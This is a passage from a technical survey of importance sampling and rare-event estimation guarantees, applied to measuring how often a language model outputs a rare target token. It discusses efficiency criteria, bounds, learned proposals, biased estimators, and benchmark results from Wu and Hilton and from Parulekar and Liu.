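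The proof rests on an inequality that involves no limit. Split the event into two parts with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Let Z₁ be the estimator that counts only hits in part 1, and let h₂ be the chance that one draw from the proposal lands in part 2. If nh₂ is less than ε, then

δ_ε ≤ √(Var(Z₁) / (n·p₁²·(ε − nh₂))) + p₂/p.

The chance that any of the n draws lands in part 2 is at most nh₂. That leaves a failure probability of ε − nh₂ for part 1, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives the square root above. If no draw lands in part 2, the estimate also omits p₂, which accounts for the last term.

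For the two-region example, the square root is 0.017. The bound on the discrepancy is therefore 0.11 when region 1 is larger and 0.93 when region 2 is larger. Both bounds are valid for one problem at one budget, but evaluating them requires p₂/p, the share of the probability in the part the proposal misses, and the draws contain no information about that share.

The main theorem of Bai and colleagues removes this unknown by taking a limit. It assumes standard large-deviations conditions and a finite number of dominating points, the locally most likely points of the event. A proposal that shifts only to the most likely dominating point is then strongly probabilistically efficient. If several points tie for most likely, a mixture over them is enough. Along the family, p₂/p and h₂ shrink exponentially while n grows subexponentially, so both terms of the bound can tend to zero.

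Weak probabilistic efficiency permits large errors. In a family where region 2 stays ten times as large as region 1 while p and nh₂ both tend to zero, an estimator that is logarithmically efficient for region 1 alone is weakly probabilistically efficient for the whole event, even though its typical estimates are 11 times too low. Bai and colleagues argue that the correct order of magnitude can be sufficient when p is tiny, but the definition doesn't guarantee even that.

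They also test a weakly efficient estimator on a random walk that can overshoot a barrier on either side. The proposal shifts to only one of two equally likely dominating points, so its estimates are about half the true value. In one setting, where p is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. A user who saw only this interval would have no reason to suspect that the estimate misses half the event.

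### How rare the event has to be

In another experiment, Bai and colleagues use a one-sided barrier. The walk has ten normal steps, and reducing their standard deviation σ makes an overshoot rarer. There are ten dominating points, one for each time at which the walk might be above the barrier. They compare a mixture of all ten points with a proposal that uses only the most likely one, at 10,000 draws per estimate. Only the mixture is logarithmically efficient. The table shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

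| σ | p | One dominating point | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 92.7% | 95.6% |
| 0.20 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.5% | 96.4% |
| 0.18 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| 0.14 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 91.4% | 95.1% |
| 0.10 | 5.6 × 10⁻²⁶ | 94.9% | 92.6% |

The single-point intervals have coverage close to the nominal 95% at p = 5.6 × 10⁻²⁶, as the theory predicts for the limit. Their coverage is worst when p is a few times 10⁻⁹, near the values that matter for a target token, so coverage can deteriorate before it improves as p shrinks. Even so, the single-point estimates came within a few percent of p at σ = 0.20, and using all ten points roughly doubled the width of the reported interval in the same test.

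A test on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, provides the clearest practical case for probabilistic efficiency. Bai and colleagues estimated how often Gaussian noise changes the prediction of a small ReLU network with two layers of 20 neurons. After a week of computation, they had found 100 dominating points but not all of them. The estimates barely changed when they used one point instead of 41, and they matched those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling produced an estimate. For three of the four noise levels, however, the single-point intervals contained the true value only 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for a mixture of 100 points.

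The single-point proposal did well here partly because the other dominating points were close by. The parts of the event that belong to those points held about a fifth of p, and nearly 1% of draws still landed there, or about 90 out of 10,000. In the invented example, no practical number of draws would reach region 2, so the MNIST result is little evidence about such a case.

Bai and colleagues themselves warn of underestimation and give an example. Let X be a standard normal variable, let the event be X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −4.04, and let the proposal shift the mean to 4. The lower tail holds 46% of the event's probability, but a draw lands there with probability 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so practically every run underestimates the event's probability by 46%. Yet the estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient along the family in which both thresholds grow in proportion. The lower tail's share shrinks along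 this family, but it doesn't fall to 10% until the event's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁹.

They say their criterion should complement the variance-based ones, mainly for problems in which nobody can find all the dominating points. Where finding them is feasible, they consider the existing criteria safer. They also state that probabilistic efficiency is itself asymptotic and can't certify an estimate at a fixed p and n. A user who doubts the result of a logarithmically efficient estimator can take more draws, but the theory of probabilistic efficiency requires n to stay moderate. They leave tests for underestimation to future work.

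### How many draws an imperfect proposal needs

Choi and Glynn analyse what importance sampling returns when the number of draws is too small. They study averages of N independent variables and let the number of draws grow exponentially, as n = e^(rN). For small r, the estimator may produce no hits. Otherwise, on a logarithmic scale, it settles on the probability of the part of the event that the proposal reaches with that many draws. This part grows with r, so the estimate rises towards p from below.

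If a proposal shifts the inputs too little, the first runs contain no hits, which at least reveals a problem. Shifting them too far is harder to notice because hits appear immediately. Those hits miss the most likely part of the event, near its boundary, so the estimate is too low without any obvious sign of error.

Choi and Glynn also derive how many draws an accurate estimate requires. The number depends on the relative entropy between the ideal proposal, which is the original distribution restricted to the event, and the actual proposal q. Relative entropy is the average of log(ideal/q) over draws from the ideal proposal. If it is H per variable, N variables require about e^(NH) draws. In their simulations with normal variables, the estimates began to stabilise at around this number of draws.

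In the two-region example, the total relative entropy is 2.4 when region 1 is larger and 20.7 when region 2 is larger, which correspond to about 11 draws and about a billion draws. These numbers agree much better with how the estimator behaves on 65,536 draws than the relative second moments do, since those are huge in both cases. They are only a rough guide, though, because the formula ignores factors that become negligible as N grows but may matter for a single problem. Computing the relative entropy also requires the ideal proposal, and hence knowledge of region 2.

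The sample variance is misleading in cases like this because the inputs that contribute most to p need not be those that contribute most to E[Z²]. When region 1 is larger, it supplies ten elevenths of p but contributes only 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to an E[Z²] of about 10⁻⁸. Someone who stops sampling once the reported relative variance falls below a preset level may therefore stop far too early.

As an alternative measure, Choi and Glynn propose logarithmic relative accuracy, the limit of

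−(1/N)·log|p̂/p − 1|

as N grows with n = e^(rN). If the limit is d, the relative error shrinks roughly like e^(−dN). They show that an estimator is logarithmically efficient exactly when d = r/2 for every r, which means that its error keeps falling like 1/√n at every budget. For other estimators, accuracy can stop improving over a range of budgets.

In their example, the average of N standard normal variables has to exceed 1 or fall below −1.2, and the proposal centres each variable at 1. Accuracy improves with the budget until the remaining error comes mostly from the lower side, which the proposal almost never reaches. It then stays flat until the budget is large enough to reach that side. Plain sampling reaches the lower side sooner, so it becomes more accurate than the proposal during the flat stretch. When N is set so that p = 10⁻⁸, the lower side holds about 0.08% of p, and plain sampling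 needs around 10¹⁴ draws to match that error. With 65,536 model calls, the shifted proposal is clearly the better choice, even though its variance is far larger than plain sampling's. Choi and Glynn conclude that the better estimator depends on the budget and on the accuracy required.

Logarithmic relative accuracy is also a limit, and its formula requires searching the whole event for the part that restricts accuracy. A user can't determine it from 65,536 draws from a language model.

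### Proposals learned from preliminary runs

The guarantees so far apply to a proposal that is fixed in advance. In practice, an algorithm often learns the proposal from preliminary runs, so the proposal and its relative error depend on the random seed. Tuffin and Ridder (2012) adapt bounded relative error to this situation in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*.

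Tuffin and Ridder's introductory example uses a variable X that has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The event is X ≤ 0.01, which has probability of about 0.00995. The proposal is another exponential distribution, and the algorithm learns its rate with the cross-entropy method, which looks for the member of a family of proposals with the smallest relative entropy from the ideal one. Here, the learned rate is one divided by the average value of X among the preliminary hits. Tuffin and Ridder repeated the procedure 100 times with 1,000 preliminary draws each, which yields about ten hits on average. The rate that minimises the variance is about 160. One repetition learned a rate of 158 and another learned 492, purely because of chance in the preliminary draws. The second had about 8.5 times the variance of the first, so it would need about 8.5 times as many final draws for the same accuracy.

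Tuffin and Ridder propose three definitions for a learned proposal:

- **In expectation.** The squared relative error, averaged over the random learning stage, stays bounded along the family.
- **Weak.** For any chosen probability below one, such as 95%, there is a constant K such that at each member of the family the relative error is at most K with more than that probability.
- **Strong.** With more than the chosen probability, the relative error is at most K at all members of the family at once.

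The version in expectation leads directly to the accuracy goal. Each learned proposal gives an unbiased estimate, so the variance of the two-stage procedure is the average of the variances under the learned proposals, and Chebyshev's inequality applies to it. The weak and strong versions describe the quality of the learned proposal, but a small fraction of runs may still produce a very bad one.

All three still describe a limit, with an unspecified constant. They also leave out the computation spent on learning, as Tuffin and Ridder point out. The number of preliminary draws may have to grow as the event becomes rarer. At p = 10⁻⁸, a thousand draws from the original distribution would almost certainly contain no hits, leaving nothing to average. For a language model, preliminary calls count towards the same budget of 65,536. Wu and Hilton's gradient-based proposal also depends on what the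 algorithm learns from the model, so it can vary from run to run. If the preliminary inputs point only towards region 1, the learned proposal will concentrate there, however carefully the algorithm tunes it.

### Estimators that are biased

The variance criteria assume an unbiased estimator. Variance measures how far the estimates spread around their own average, so it measures their distance from p only if that average is p. An estimator that always returns 10⁻¹⁰, whatever the model, has zero variance. When p = 10⁻⁸, its logarithmic ratio is 2.5. The maximum for an unbiased estimator is 2, so by this criterion the constant estimator would score better because it underestimates p.

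This matters because some estimators for language models extrapolate. They fit a distribution to activations or logits from ordinary inputs, then calculate how much of it lies where the model would output t. Quadratic Logit Decomposition does this with activations. If the fitted distribution has the wrong tail, fitting it to more inputs doesn't remove the error. Suppose p is 10⁻⁸ and the estimates average 3 × 10⁻⁸, with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹. The relative error, defined as standard deviation divided by p, is only 10%, but practically every estimate is about three times p.

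The obvious repair is to replace the variance with the mean squared error, the average squared distance from p. Dividing by p² gives

E[(p̂ − p)²]/p² = Var(p̂)/p² + ((E[p̂] − p)/p)².

For an unbiased estimator the last term is zero, so the formula reduces to the squared relative error. The table applies the formula at p = 10⁻⁸ with 65,536 model calls. Both extrapolations have a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹.

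| Estimator | Variance term | Bias term | Relative mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,526 | 0 | 1,526 |
| Extrapolation, three times too high | 0.01 | 4 | 4.01 |
| Always zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extrapolation, three times too low | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Chebyshev's argument still works for a biased estimator, with the mean squared error in place of the variance. It guarantees an estimate within 10% of p in 95% of runs only if the relative mean squared error is at most 0.0005, so the bias can be at most about 2% of p. Averaging more draws reduces only the variance term, so for many biased estimators no budget is large enough. The relative second moment of a single sample also no longer determines the error at a given n, so the whole estimator has to be assessed at the budget it will have.

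A bound on the relative mean squared error along a family also doesn't exclude an estimator that always returns zero, unless the bound is below one. That estimator has a relative mean squared error of exactly one at every p, so it would satisfy a version of bounded relative error based on this measure. The measure penalises overestimates more than underestimates. An estimate ten times too high scores 81, while one ten times too low scores 0.81. The underestimate may well be the more dangerous mistake for someone worried about a harmful output.

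The minimal relative discrepancy of Bai and colleagues applies unchanged to biased estimators, since its definition involves only p̂ and p. It is about 2.2 for the extrapolation that is three times too high, and 1 for the estimate of zero. But repeated runs of a biased estimator show only its spread, so computing either the discrepancy or the mean squared error requires the value of p from another source.

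## Guarantees that need no family of problems

Some results hold for a single input distribution, event and number of draws, without taking a limit, so the user doesn't have to choose a rarity parameter. Most of them require knowledge of the triggering inputs, meaning the inputs on which M outputs t.

### The sample size from Chebyshev's inequality

The Chebyshev sample size, (m − 1)/(εδ²), guarantees the accuracy goal for a single problem. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it is 2,000(m − 1) draws. At one model call per draw, a budget of 65,536 calls is enough for any estimator with m below about 33.8. The shifted proposal for the Gaussian tail at γ = 5 has m = 6.7 and needs 11,400 draws. The token-replacement proposal, with m of about 42,600, needs 85 million.

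Bai and colleagues stress that this number of draws is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-region example with region 1 larger, it is 1.7 × 10¹¹, although 65,536 draws meet the goal.

To use the formula, we need an upper limit on m. By definition,

m = (1/p²) · Σ D(x)²/q(x), summed over the triggering inputs x.

The target probability p is the sum of D(x) over the same inputs. Someone who knew enough about these inputs to calculate m could usually calculate p as well.

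### What a run without hits proves

Plain sampling gives an upper bound on p that requires no such knowledge. The probability that n independent draws from D contain no hits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3.0/n.

After 2¹⁶ draws without a hit, the upper bound on p, the probability of a hit on each draw, is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence. If p were any larger, a run of that length without hits would have a probability below 5%. After 2³² draws without a hit, the bound is 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. With one hit in 2¹⁶ draws, the bound is 7.2 × 10⁻⁵.

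These bounds are exact for any model if the draws are independent and come from D, but they can be far from p. If 2.5 billion inputs a day followed D, a bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ would allow 114,000 events a day, while a target probability of 10⁻⁸ would mean 25.

The same draws can be used for every target token, but the confidence level then needs adjusting. For the bounds on all 48,262 tokens to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the no-hit bound after 2¹⁶ draws must rise to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴.

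Choosing the inputs more cleverly can't improve the bound much if the model could be any function. Suppose the inputs are divided into 69,000 groups of nearly equal probability under D, and the model outputs t on exactly one group, chosen at random. Then p is 1/69,000, and 65,536 queries touch at most 65,536 groups, so they miss the chosen group with a probability of just over 5%. After a run without hits, a fixed upper bound that holds with 95% confidence for every model must therefore be at least 1/69,000, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is about a third of the plain-sampling bound. Margins don't help, because an arbitrary function can have the same margin on every input outside the group. A much lower bound has to use specific properties of M.

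### One-sided bounds from importance sampling

Importance sampling can give a lower bound on p. The estimate p̂ is never negative and its average is p, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20p in at most 5% of runs. With 95% confidence, p is therefore more than p̂/20. This holds even if the proposal distribution q can't produce some triggering inputs, because missing them only lowers the average of p̂.

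The lower bound is often much tighter if the user fixes a weight c in advance and ignores all heavier hits. Each draw then contributes between 0 and c, and after 65,536 draws the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound puts p above the average contribution minus 0.0048c. In the two-region example with region 2 larger, the lower bound is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹, and the true value is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

An upper bound is harder to obtain. Let h be the probability that a draw from q is a hit, and let w be the largest weight any input can have. Since p is the sum of q(x) times the weight over all triggering inputs, p ≤ w·h. After 65,536 draws without a hit, h is at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, so p is at most w times that number.

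If D and q both draw each token independently, w is easy to compute because it is the product of the largest ratios at each position. But if q covers every possible input, the weights average exactly 1, so w is at least 1 and the resulting bound is never better than the one from plain sampling.

The upper bound can remain far above the estimate even when a run finds many hits. Suppose half the draws come from D and half from a specialised proposal, which limits every weight to 2. A run may contain thousands of hits with weights near 10⁻⁸ and none that are much heavier. Triggering inputs with heavier weights could still have a total probability of up to 2 × 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ = 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ under D. If the estimate is 10⁻⁸, the upper bound without further assumptions is about 9,000 times larger.

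### The divergence from the ideal proposal

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, replace the second moment with a quantity that depends less on rare, heavy draws. That quantity is the relative entropy that Choi and Glynn used, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write D* for the ideal proposal, which is D restricted to the triggering inputs, and let u(x) = D*(x)/q(x). For a hit, u is its weight divided by p. The divergence of q from D* is

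K = Σ D*(x) · log u(x),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when q is the ideal proposal and positive otherwise.

The theorem for rare events has two parts. Let Y be a draw from D*, and let s be any number that is at least zero. If n = e^(K+s), then

E|p̂/p − 1| ≤ e^(−s/4) + 2·√Pr(log u(Y) > K + s/2).

If n = e^(K−s), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

Pr(p̂ ≥ (1 − δ)p) ≤ e^(−s/2) + Pr(log u(Y) ≤ K − s/2)/(1 − δ).

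About e^K draws are therefore both necessary and sufficient if log u(Y) is rarely far from its average K. More precisely, both right-hand sides are small once s is several times the typical fluctuation of log u(Y). The inequalities themselves hold for any proposal that can produce every triggering input.

In plain sampling, the simplest case, q = D, so u equals 1/p on every triggering input and K = log(1/p). The required number of draws, e^K, is therefore 1/p. Because log u(Y) is constant, the probability terms are zero for positive s. The mean relative distance from p is then at most (np)^(−1/4) when np exceeds one. When np is below one, the estimate reaches (1 − δ)p with probability at most √(np). With 65,536 draws at p = 10⁻⁸, this bound is 2.6%, and the actual probability is 0.07%.

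The sufficiency part of the theorem can't guarantee the accuracy goal with this budget. Even if K is zero, e^(−s/4) equals 1/16 at n = 65,536, so Markov's inequality shows only that the estimate is more than 10% off in at most 62.5% of runs. Guaranteeing the goal with this bound would take 1.6 billion draws, even though a single draw gives p exactly when K = 0. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find optimal error bounds. Their theorem is more useful for showing that a proposal will fail than for showing that it will succeed.

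### When the variance and the divergence disagree

The average of u(Y) is m, and the logarithm is concave, so K ≤ log m and therefore e^K ≤ m. For the Gaussian tail at γ = 5, the shifted proposal has e^K of about 5.1, close to its m of 6.7. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) find that, as the input noise shrinks, the sample sizes required under the two measures grow at the same rate for this kind of proposal.

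For other proposals, the gap can be infinite. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) studies the normal proposal whose mean and variance match those of the ideal one. At γ = 5, its mean is 5.19 and its variance is 0.033. Its tail is so thin that very large values of X receive enormous weights, which makes m infinite, so Chebyshev's inequality gives no sample size. But e^K is only about 1.5, and the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis limits the mean relative distance from p to 18% with 65,536 draws.

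Beh and colleagues also show that p̂/p tends to one exactly when u(Y)/n tends to zero in probability. This means that any single typical triggering input must contribute a negligible share of the estimate. But the condition describes a sequence of problems, so we can't use it to certify a run on one model.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) uses several measures of divergence between a fixed target and proposal to derive necessary sample sizes. One measure, the chi-squared divergence, equals m − 1 when the target is the ideal proposal. About this many draws are needed for accuracy over a whole class of functions. A single estimate can need far fewer, as in the two-region example.

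### Why the sample variance is a poor stopping rule

Users often stop sampling once the estimated variance of p̂ falls below a tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule is unsound for importance sampling in general. For any tolerance τ, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance is below τ with probability at least 1 − 4τ. This sample size depends only on τ, not on the target, the proposal or the function being averaged, as long as the function's mean square under the target is at most one. But the number of draws needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large.

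This argument is mainly conceptual, because their bound on that sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for τ = 0.1. They also have no proof for self-normalised versions of the rule, which seem to include the usual practice of dividing the variance by p̂². Their numerical example is more practical. The proposal is the distribution of the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, the target is the same distribution for a coin with a 70% chance of heads, and the true value of the quantity being estimated is 1. The relative second moment is about 2.8 million. Across a million draws, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and misrepresented the actual error.

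They warn that estimating K from the draws would probably fail for the same reason, because that is also an importance-sampling estimate. Their alternative diagnostic is the largest weight's share of the total weight in a run, averaged over repeated runs. For a target token, only the weights of hits count. If the average share is below a threshold such as 0.01, the user accepts the sample size. The calculation doesn't require p, which cancels from the ratio. In their coin example, the diagnostic showed that small samples had not converged. They estimated the average share from 500 runs at each sample size, which would take about 33 million calls if each run used 65,536.

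Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that an accurate estimate requires the largest weight to be a small share of the total, though with an unspecified constant. They show that a small share is sufficient only in certain settings, and they give a counterexample. Its proposal is uniform on the numbers 1 to N, while its target puts slightly more than half its probability on N and spreads the rest evenly. Until a draw lands on N, all weights are equal, so the largest has a tiny share, yet the estimate is about half the true value. The same problem occurs in the two-region example, where about 32,768 hits of equal weight give a share of 0.00003, far below the threshold, even when the estimate is 11 times too low.

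A low hit rate can, however, show that a proposal is bad. Beh and colleagues prove that the hit probability h is at least e^(−K). If 65,536 draws from q contain no hits, h is at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, so e^K is at least about 22,000. But e^K can also be large when hits are common. In the two-region example with region 2 larger, half the draws are hits and e^K is about a billion.

### Certificates from the structure of the model

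An algorithm that can show where the triggering inputs lie allows a much better guarantee. For normal inputs and a piecewise linear model, the search for dominating points can show this, which gives the upper bound derived earlier, r·exp(−R²/2), on the weight of a hit. For the Gaussian tail at γ = 5, with r = 1 and R = 5, this upper bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound then guarantees that 65,536 draws give an estimate within 7% of p in at least 95% of runs. This meets the accuracy goal for one problem without taking an asymptotic limit or knowing p or m.

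The guarantee depends on a complete search. For larger problems, Li and colleagues use a single point, and the theory then applies only if that point dominates the whole event. They note that this condition is hard to verify in high dimensions.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, address systems whose internal structure is unavailable by asking only for an upper bound. In the notation used here, their relaxed efficiency certificate requires

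Pr(p̂ < (1 − δ)p) ≤ ε,

with a number of draws that grows no faster than a polynomial in log(1/p). Only underestimates count as failures, so an estimator that always returns 1 would qualify. Whether a certified bound is useful depends on how close it is to p.

Their method assumes that the event is orthogonally monotone: if an input belongs to the event, increasing any of its coordinates keeps it there. For a car following another, this might mean that if one sequence of braking actions causes a crash, harder braking at any moment would too. Conversely, each safe input proves that every milder input is safe as well. The method has four steps:

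- Run the system on a first batch of inputs and record which ones are safe.
- Mark every input that is milder than one of the safe ones.
- Train a ReLU classifier, and lower its threshold until everything it calls safe lies inside the marked region. What remains must contain the whole event.
- Find the dominating points of this larger set and estimate its probability by importance sampling.

In a test with two inputs and two dominating points, the upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true probability, even when it was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. An adaptive method with a single normal proposal found only one of the points, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. The second test simulated a car-following system with 15 random inputs. At one setting, the classifier's region had 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the unsmoothed marked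 region. Arief and colleagues describe this system only as close to monotone, so the certificate doesn't strictly cover it.

Part of the certificate applies to a single problem, and part is asymptotic. If the event is monotone, the learned set contains it whatever the size of the first batch, so the set's probability is at least p. The sample size requirement for estimating that probability is asymptotic, because the definition specifies only how the sample size grows. Since the classifier is piecewise linear and the inputs are normal, the bound on the weights described above can replace this requirement with a finite calculation.

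Monotonicity has no clear meaning for M, D and t, because tokens have no order in which one is more extreme than another. Arief and colleagues suggest learning a different representation of the inputs in which the event is monotone, but someone would still have to prove that it is. Without such a property, a miss rules out only the one input tested, out of as many as 10¹⁵⁹ possible inputs.

### What draws can establish

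The second moment, the divergence and the share of undiscovered regions are sums or averages over the triggering inputs, so for a trained network they are as hard to know as p. The table lists each guarantee's requirements and whether draws can establish them.

| Guarantee | What it requires | Can draws establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound from a run without hits | Independent draws from D | The user controls this |
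| Lower bound from importance sampling | Correct weights | The user controls this |
| Chebyshev sample size | An upper limit on m | No, unseen heavy hits may dominate m |
| Proof that n is too small, from Chatterjee and Diaconis | A lower limit on K and a limit on the spread of log u | Partly, since a lack of hits shows that K is large |
| Proof that n is large enough, from Chatterjee and Diaconis | An upper limit on K and a limit on the spread of log u | No |
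| Discrepancy bound of Bai and colleagues | The missed part's share of p and its hit probability under q | Not the share |
| Limit on weights from dominating points | Normal inputs, a piecewise linear model and a complete search | No, this takes optimisation |
| Certificate of Arief and colleagues | Normal inputs and a monotone event | Draws can refute monotonicity but not confirm it |

For a language model, an accurate two-sided estimate at p = 10⁻⁸ with 65,536 calls therefore depends on an assumption about triggering inputs that the run didn't find. The weakest useful assumption is that these inputs account for only a small share of p. If they may account for up to 5% of p, and the tolerance is 10%, sampling error must stay within the remaining 5%. If they may account for half of p, even a perfect estimate for the inputs found can be 50% too low.

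## Scoring estimators against measured probabilities at a fixed budget

A single run can't show whether an estimator has missed an important group of triggering inputs. Researchers can look for such misses on easier targets, whose probabilities are large enough to measure directly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the model M, the input distribution D and a list of target tokens.
2. Run the model on a very large number of inputs from D and record how often it outputs each token. These frequencies are the reference probabilities.
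3. Give each estimator a much smaller budget and collect its estimate for every token on the list.
4. Compare each estimate with its reference probability, using a loss function, and average the losses over the tokens.

The loss depends on the distance between the estimate and the reference probability, so it requires no rarity parameter and can score biased estimators.

### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

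Wu and Hilton applied this procedure to language models in a 2024 paper (ICLR 2025). They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. For each of the 24 combinations, they ran the model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. Every run outputs a token, so the same runs provide reference probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They then picked 256 tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two of the hexadecimal combinations had fewer such tokens (159 and 135), so they used them all. They allowed each estimator roughly 2¹⁶ model calls, in which plain sampling would produce any given one of these tokens at most 0.66 times on average.

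Two of their four estimators use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, called the gradient sampler below, draws the token at each position independently. If D gives token x the probability Dᵢ(x) at position i, the proposal distribution gives it a probability proportional to

Dᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where sᵢ(x) is the average effect of x on the target logit, as estimated from gradients, and T is a constant that controls how strongly the proposal favours helpful tokens. The sampler starts from D and updates sᵢ after each of 256 batches of 256 inputs. Since it treats positions separately, it works badly if the model outputs the target only when, say, the last two tokens match.

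Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can account for such combinations because its proposal distribution weights each whole input x by D(x) · exp(target logit/T). The sampler can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through it, replacing one token at a time, and discards the first third of its steps.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) estimates the probability from synthetic activations rather than by searching for triggering inputs. It runs the model on 65,536 inputs from D and records the activation vector just before the output matrix. After rescaling the vectors, it splits each into a part a along a chosen direction and a remainder b. It then pairs every a with every b, which gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, synthetic activations, and returns the fraction that would make t the top token. The method assumes that a and b are independent. The rescaling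 removes correlation between them, but other dependence can remain and bias the estimate.

Wu and Hilton also calculate that QLD needs about p^(−1/2) samples to produce positive estimates consistently in an idealised case where a and b are independent normal variables that contribute equally to the event. Plain sampling needs about 1/p. QLD's requirement grows too fast for logarithmic efficiency, but at p = 10⁻⁹ it is only about 32,000 samples, which is within the budget. If b contributes twice as much as a, the requirement becomes p^(−5/9), or 100,000 samples at the same p, which exceeds the budget.

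The fourth estimator is the baseline that treats the margin as normally distributed. The table gives each estimator's average loss over the eight input distributions, where lower is better. The first row uses the single best constant for all tokens in place of plain sampling, which would nearly always return zero.

| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
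| Normal margin | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gradient sampler | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk sampler | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling had the lowest loss on all three models, with the gradient sampler doing best on the smallest model and the random-walk sampler on the other two. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to interactions between tokens, which they expect to matter more in larger models.

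### From the score to the relative error

The loss in the table is the Itakura–Saito loss. For a reference probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. To connect it with the relative error, write p̂ = (1 + e)p, so that e is the estimate's deviation from p as a fraction of p. The loss becomes

1/(1 + e) + ln(1 + e) − 1 = e²/2 − 2e³/3 + …

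For small deviations, the loss is therefore about half of e². Averaged over repeated runs, it is half the relative mean squared error, which includes bias. If the estimator is unbiased and averages n independent samples, the average loss is about half the squared relative error, or

(m − 1)/(2n),

where m is the relative second moment. Bounded relative error keeps m below some unspecified constant along a whole family. The score measures the resulting error at particular values of p and a particular n, without needing a family.

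By this conversion, the benchmark results are far from the accuracy goal. A relative error of 10% corresponds to a loss of about 0.005. The shifted proposal for the Gaussian tail, with m = 6.7, would score about 0.00004 after 65,536 draws. The best average loss for the four-layer model is 1.48, equal to the loss of a single estimate that is too low by a factor of 3.8 or too high by a factor of 11. Wu and Hilton also report the average squared difference between ln p̂ and ln p, which ranks the estimators in the same order on the four-layer model. The random-walk sampler's average squared difference on that model is 2.81, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about five, compared with a factor of 14 for the best constant.

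At such large errors, half the squared relative error approximates the loss poorly. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4 and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, but the relative mean squared error is far larger for the overestimate.

Even for small errors, the published scores don't exactly measure the error of the raw estimates. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns, so Wu and Hilton first replace each estimate x with a·xᶜ + b. They choose a, b and c separately for each estimator and input distribution to minimise the loss, and score each token using values fitted to the other tokens. This correction would remove almost all the error of an estimator that was always three times too high. A user with one unmeasured target token has no reference probabilities for fitting the correction.

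### Splitting in activation space

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu tested a new estimator on the same models, input distributions and range of probabilities. The estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (called activation splitting below), applies splitting to the vector that enters the model's final normalisation layer. It first runs the model on 65,536 inputs from D and fits the resulting activations with a product of Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal distribution. It then moves a population of 2,000 activation vectors towards the event, using the margin as the score. At each level, it refills the population from the 40% with the highest margins and gives each copy 900 random steps.

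For p = 10⁻⁸ this takes about 20 levels, so the method evaluates the last layer about 36 million times. Each evaluation takes less compute than a full model call, but together they take substantial time. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for the random-walk sampler, 72 for the gradient sampler and 1.3 for QLD. Counting only model calls leaves out this difference. It also leaves out that QLD and activation splitting can reuse the same 65,536 calls for every target token, while the two importance samplers need new calls for each one.

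Even idealised splitting is unbiased only for the distribution it samples from, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the true one. Parulekar and Liu tested this on twelve tokens with hexadecimal inputs. When they used a normal distribution instead of the Student-t, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. That share was 8% with the chosen Student-t and zero with a still heavier-tailed one.

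### A ranking that depends on the loss

Parulekar and Liu score raw estimates, without Wu and Hilton's correction. Their loss has a parameter α that sets how heavily it penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. In its simplest form, the loss is

∫ (u − 1)·u^(−α) du, from u = 1 to u = p̂/p.

At α = 2 this is the Itakura–Saito loss, and at α = 1.5 an estimate ten times too high gets the same loss as one ten times too low. Near u = 1, the factor u^(−α) is close to one, so for small deviations the integral is about e²/2 for any α.

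| Estimate | Half the squared deviation | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/100 | 0.49 | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| p/10 | 0.41 | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| 0.9p | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.0058 |
| 1.1p | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 0.0044 |
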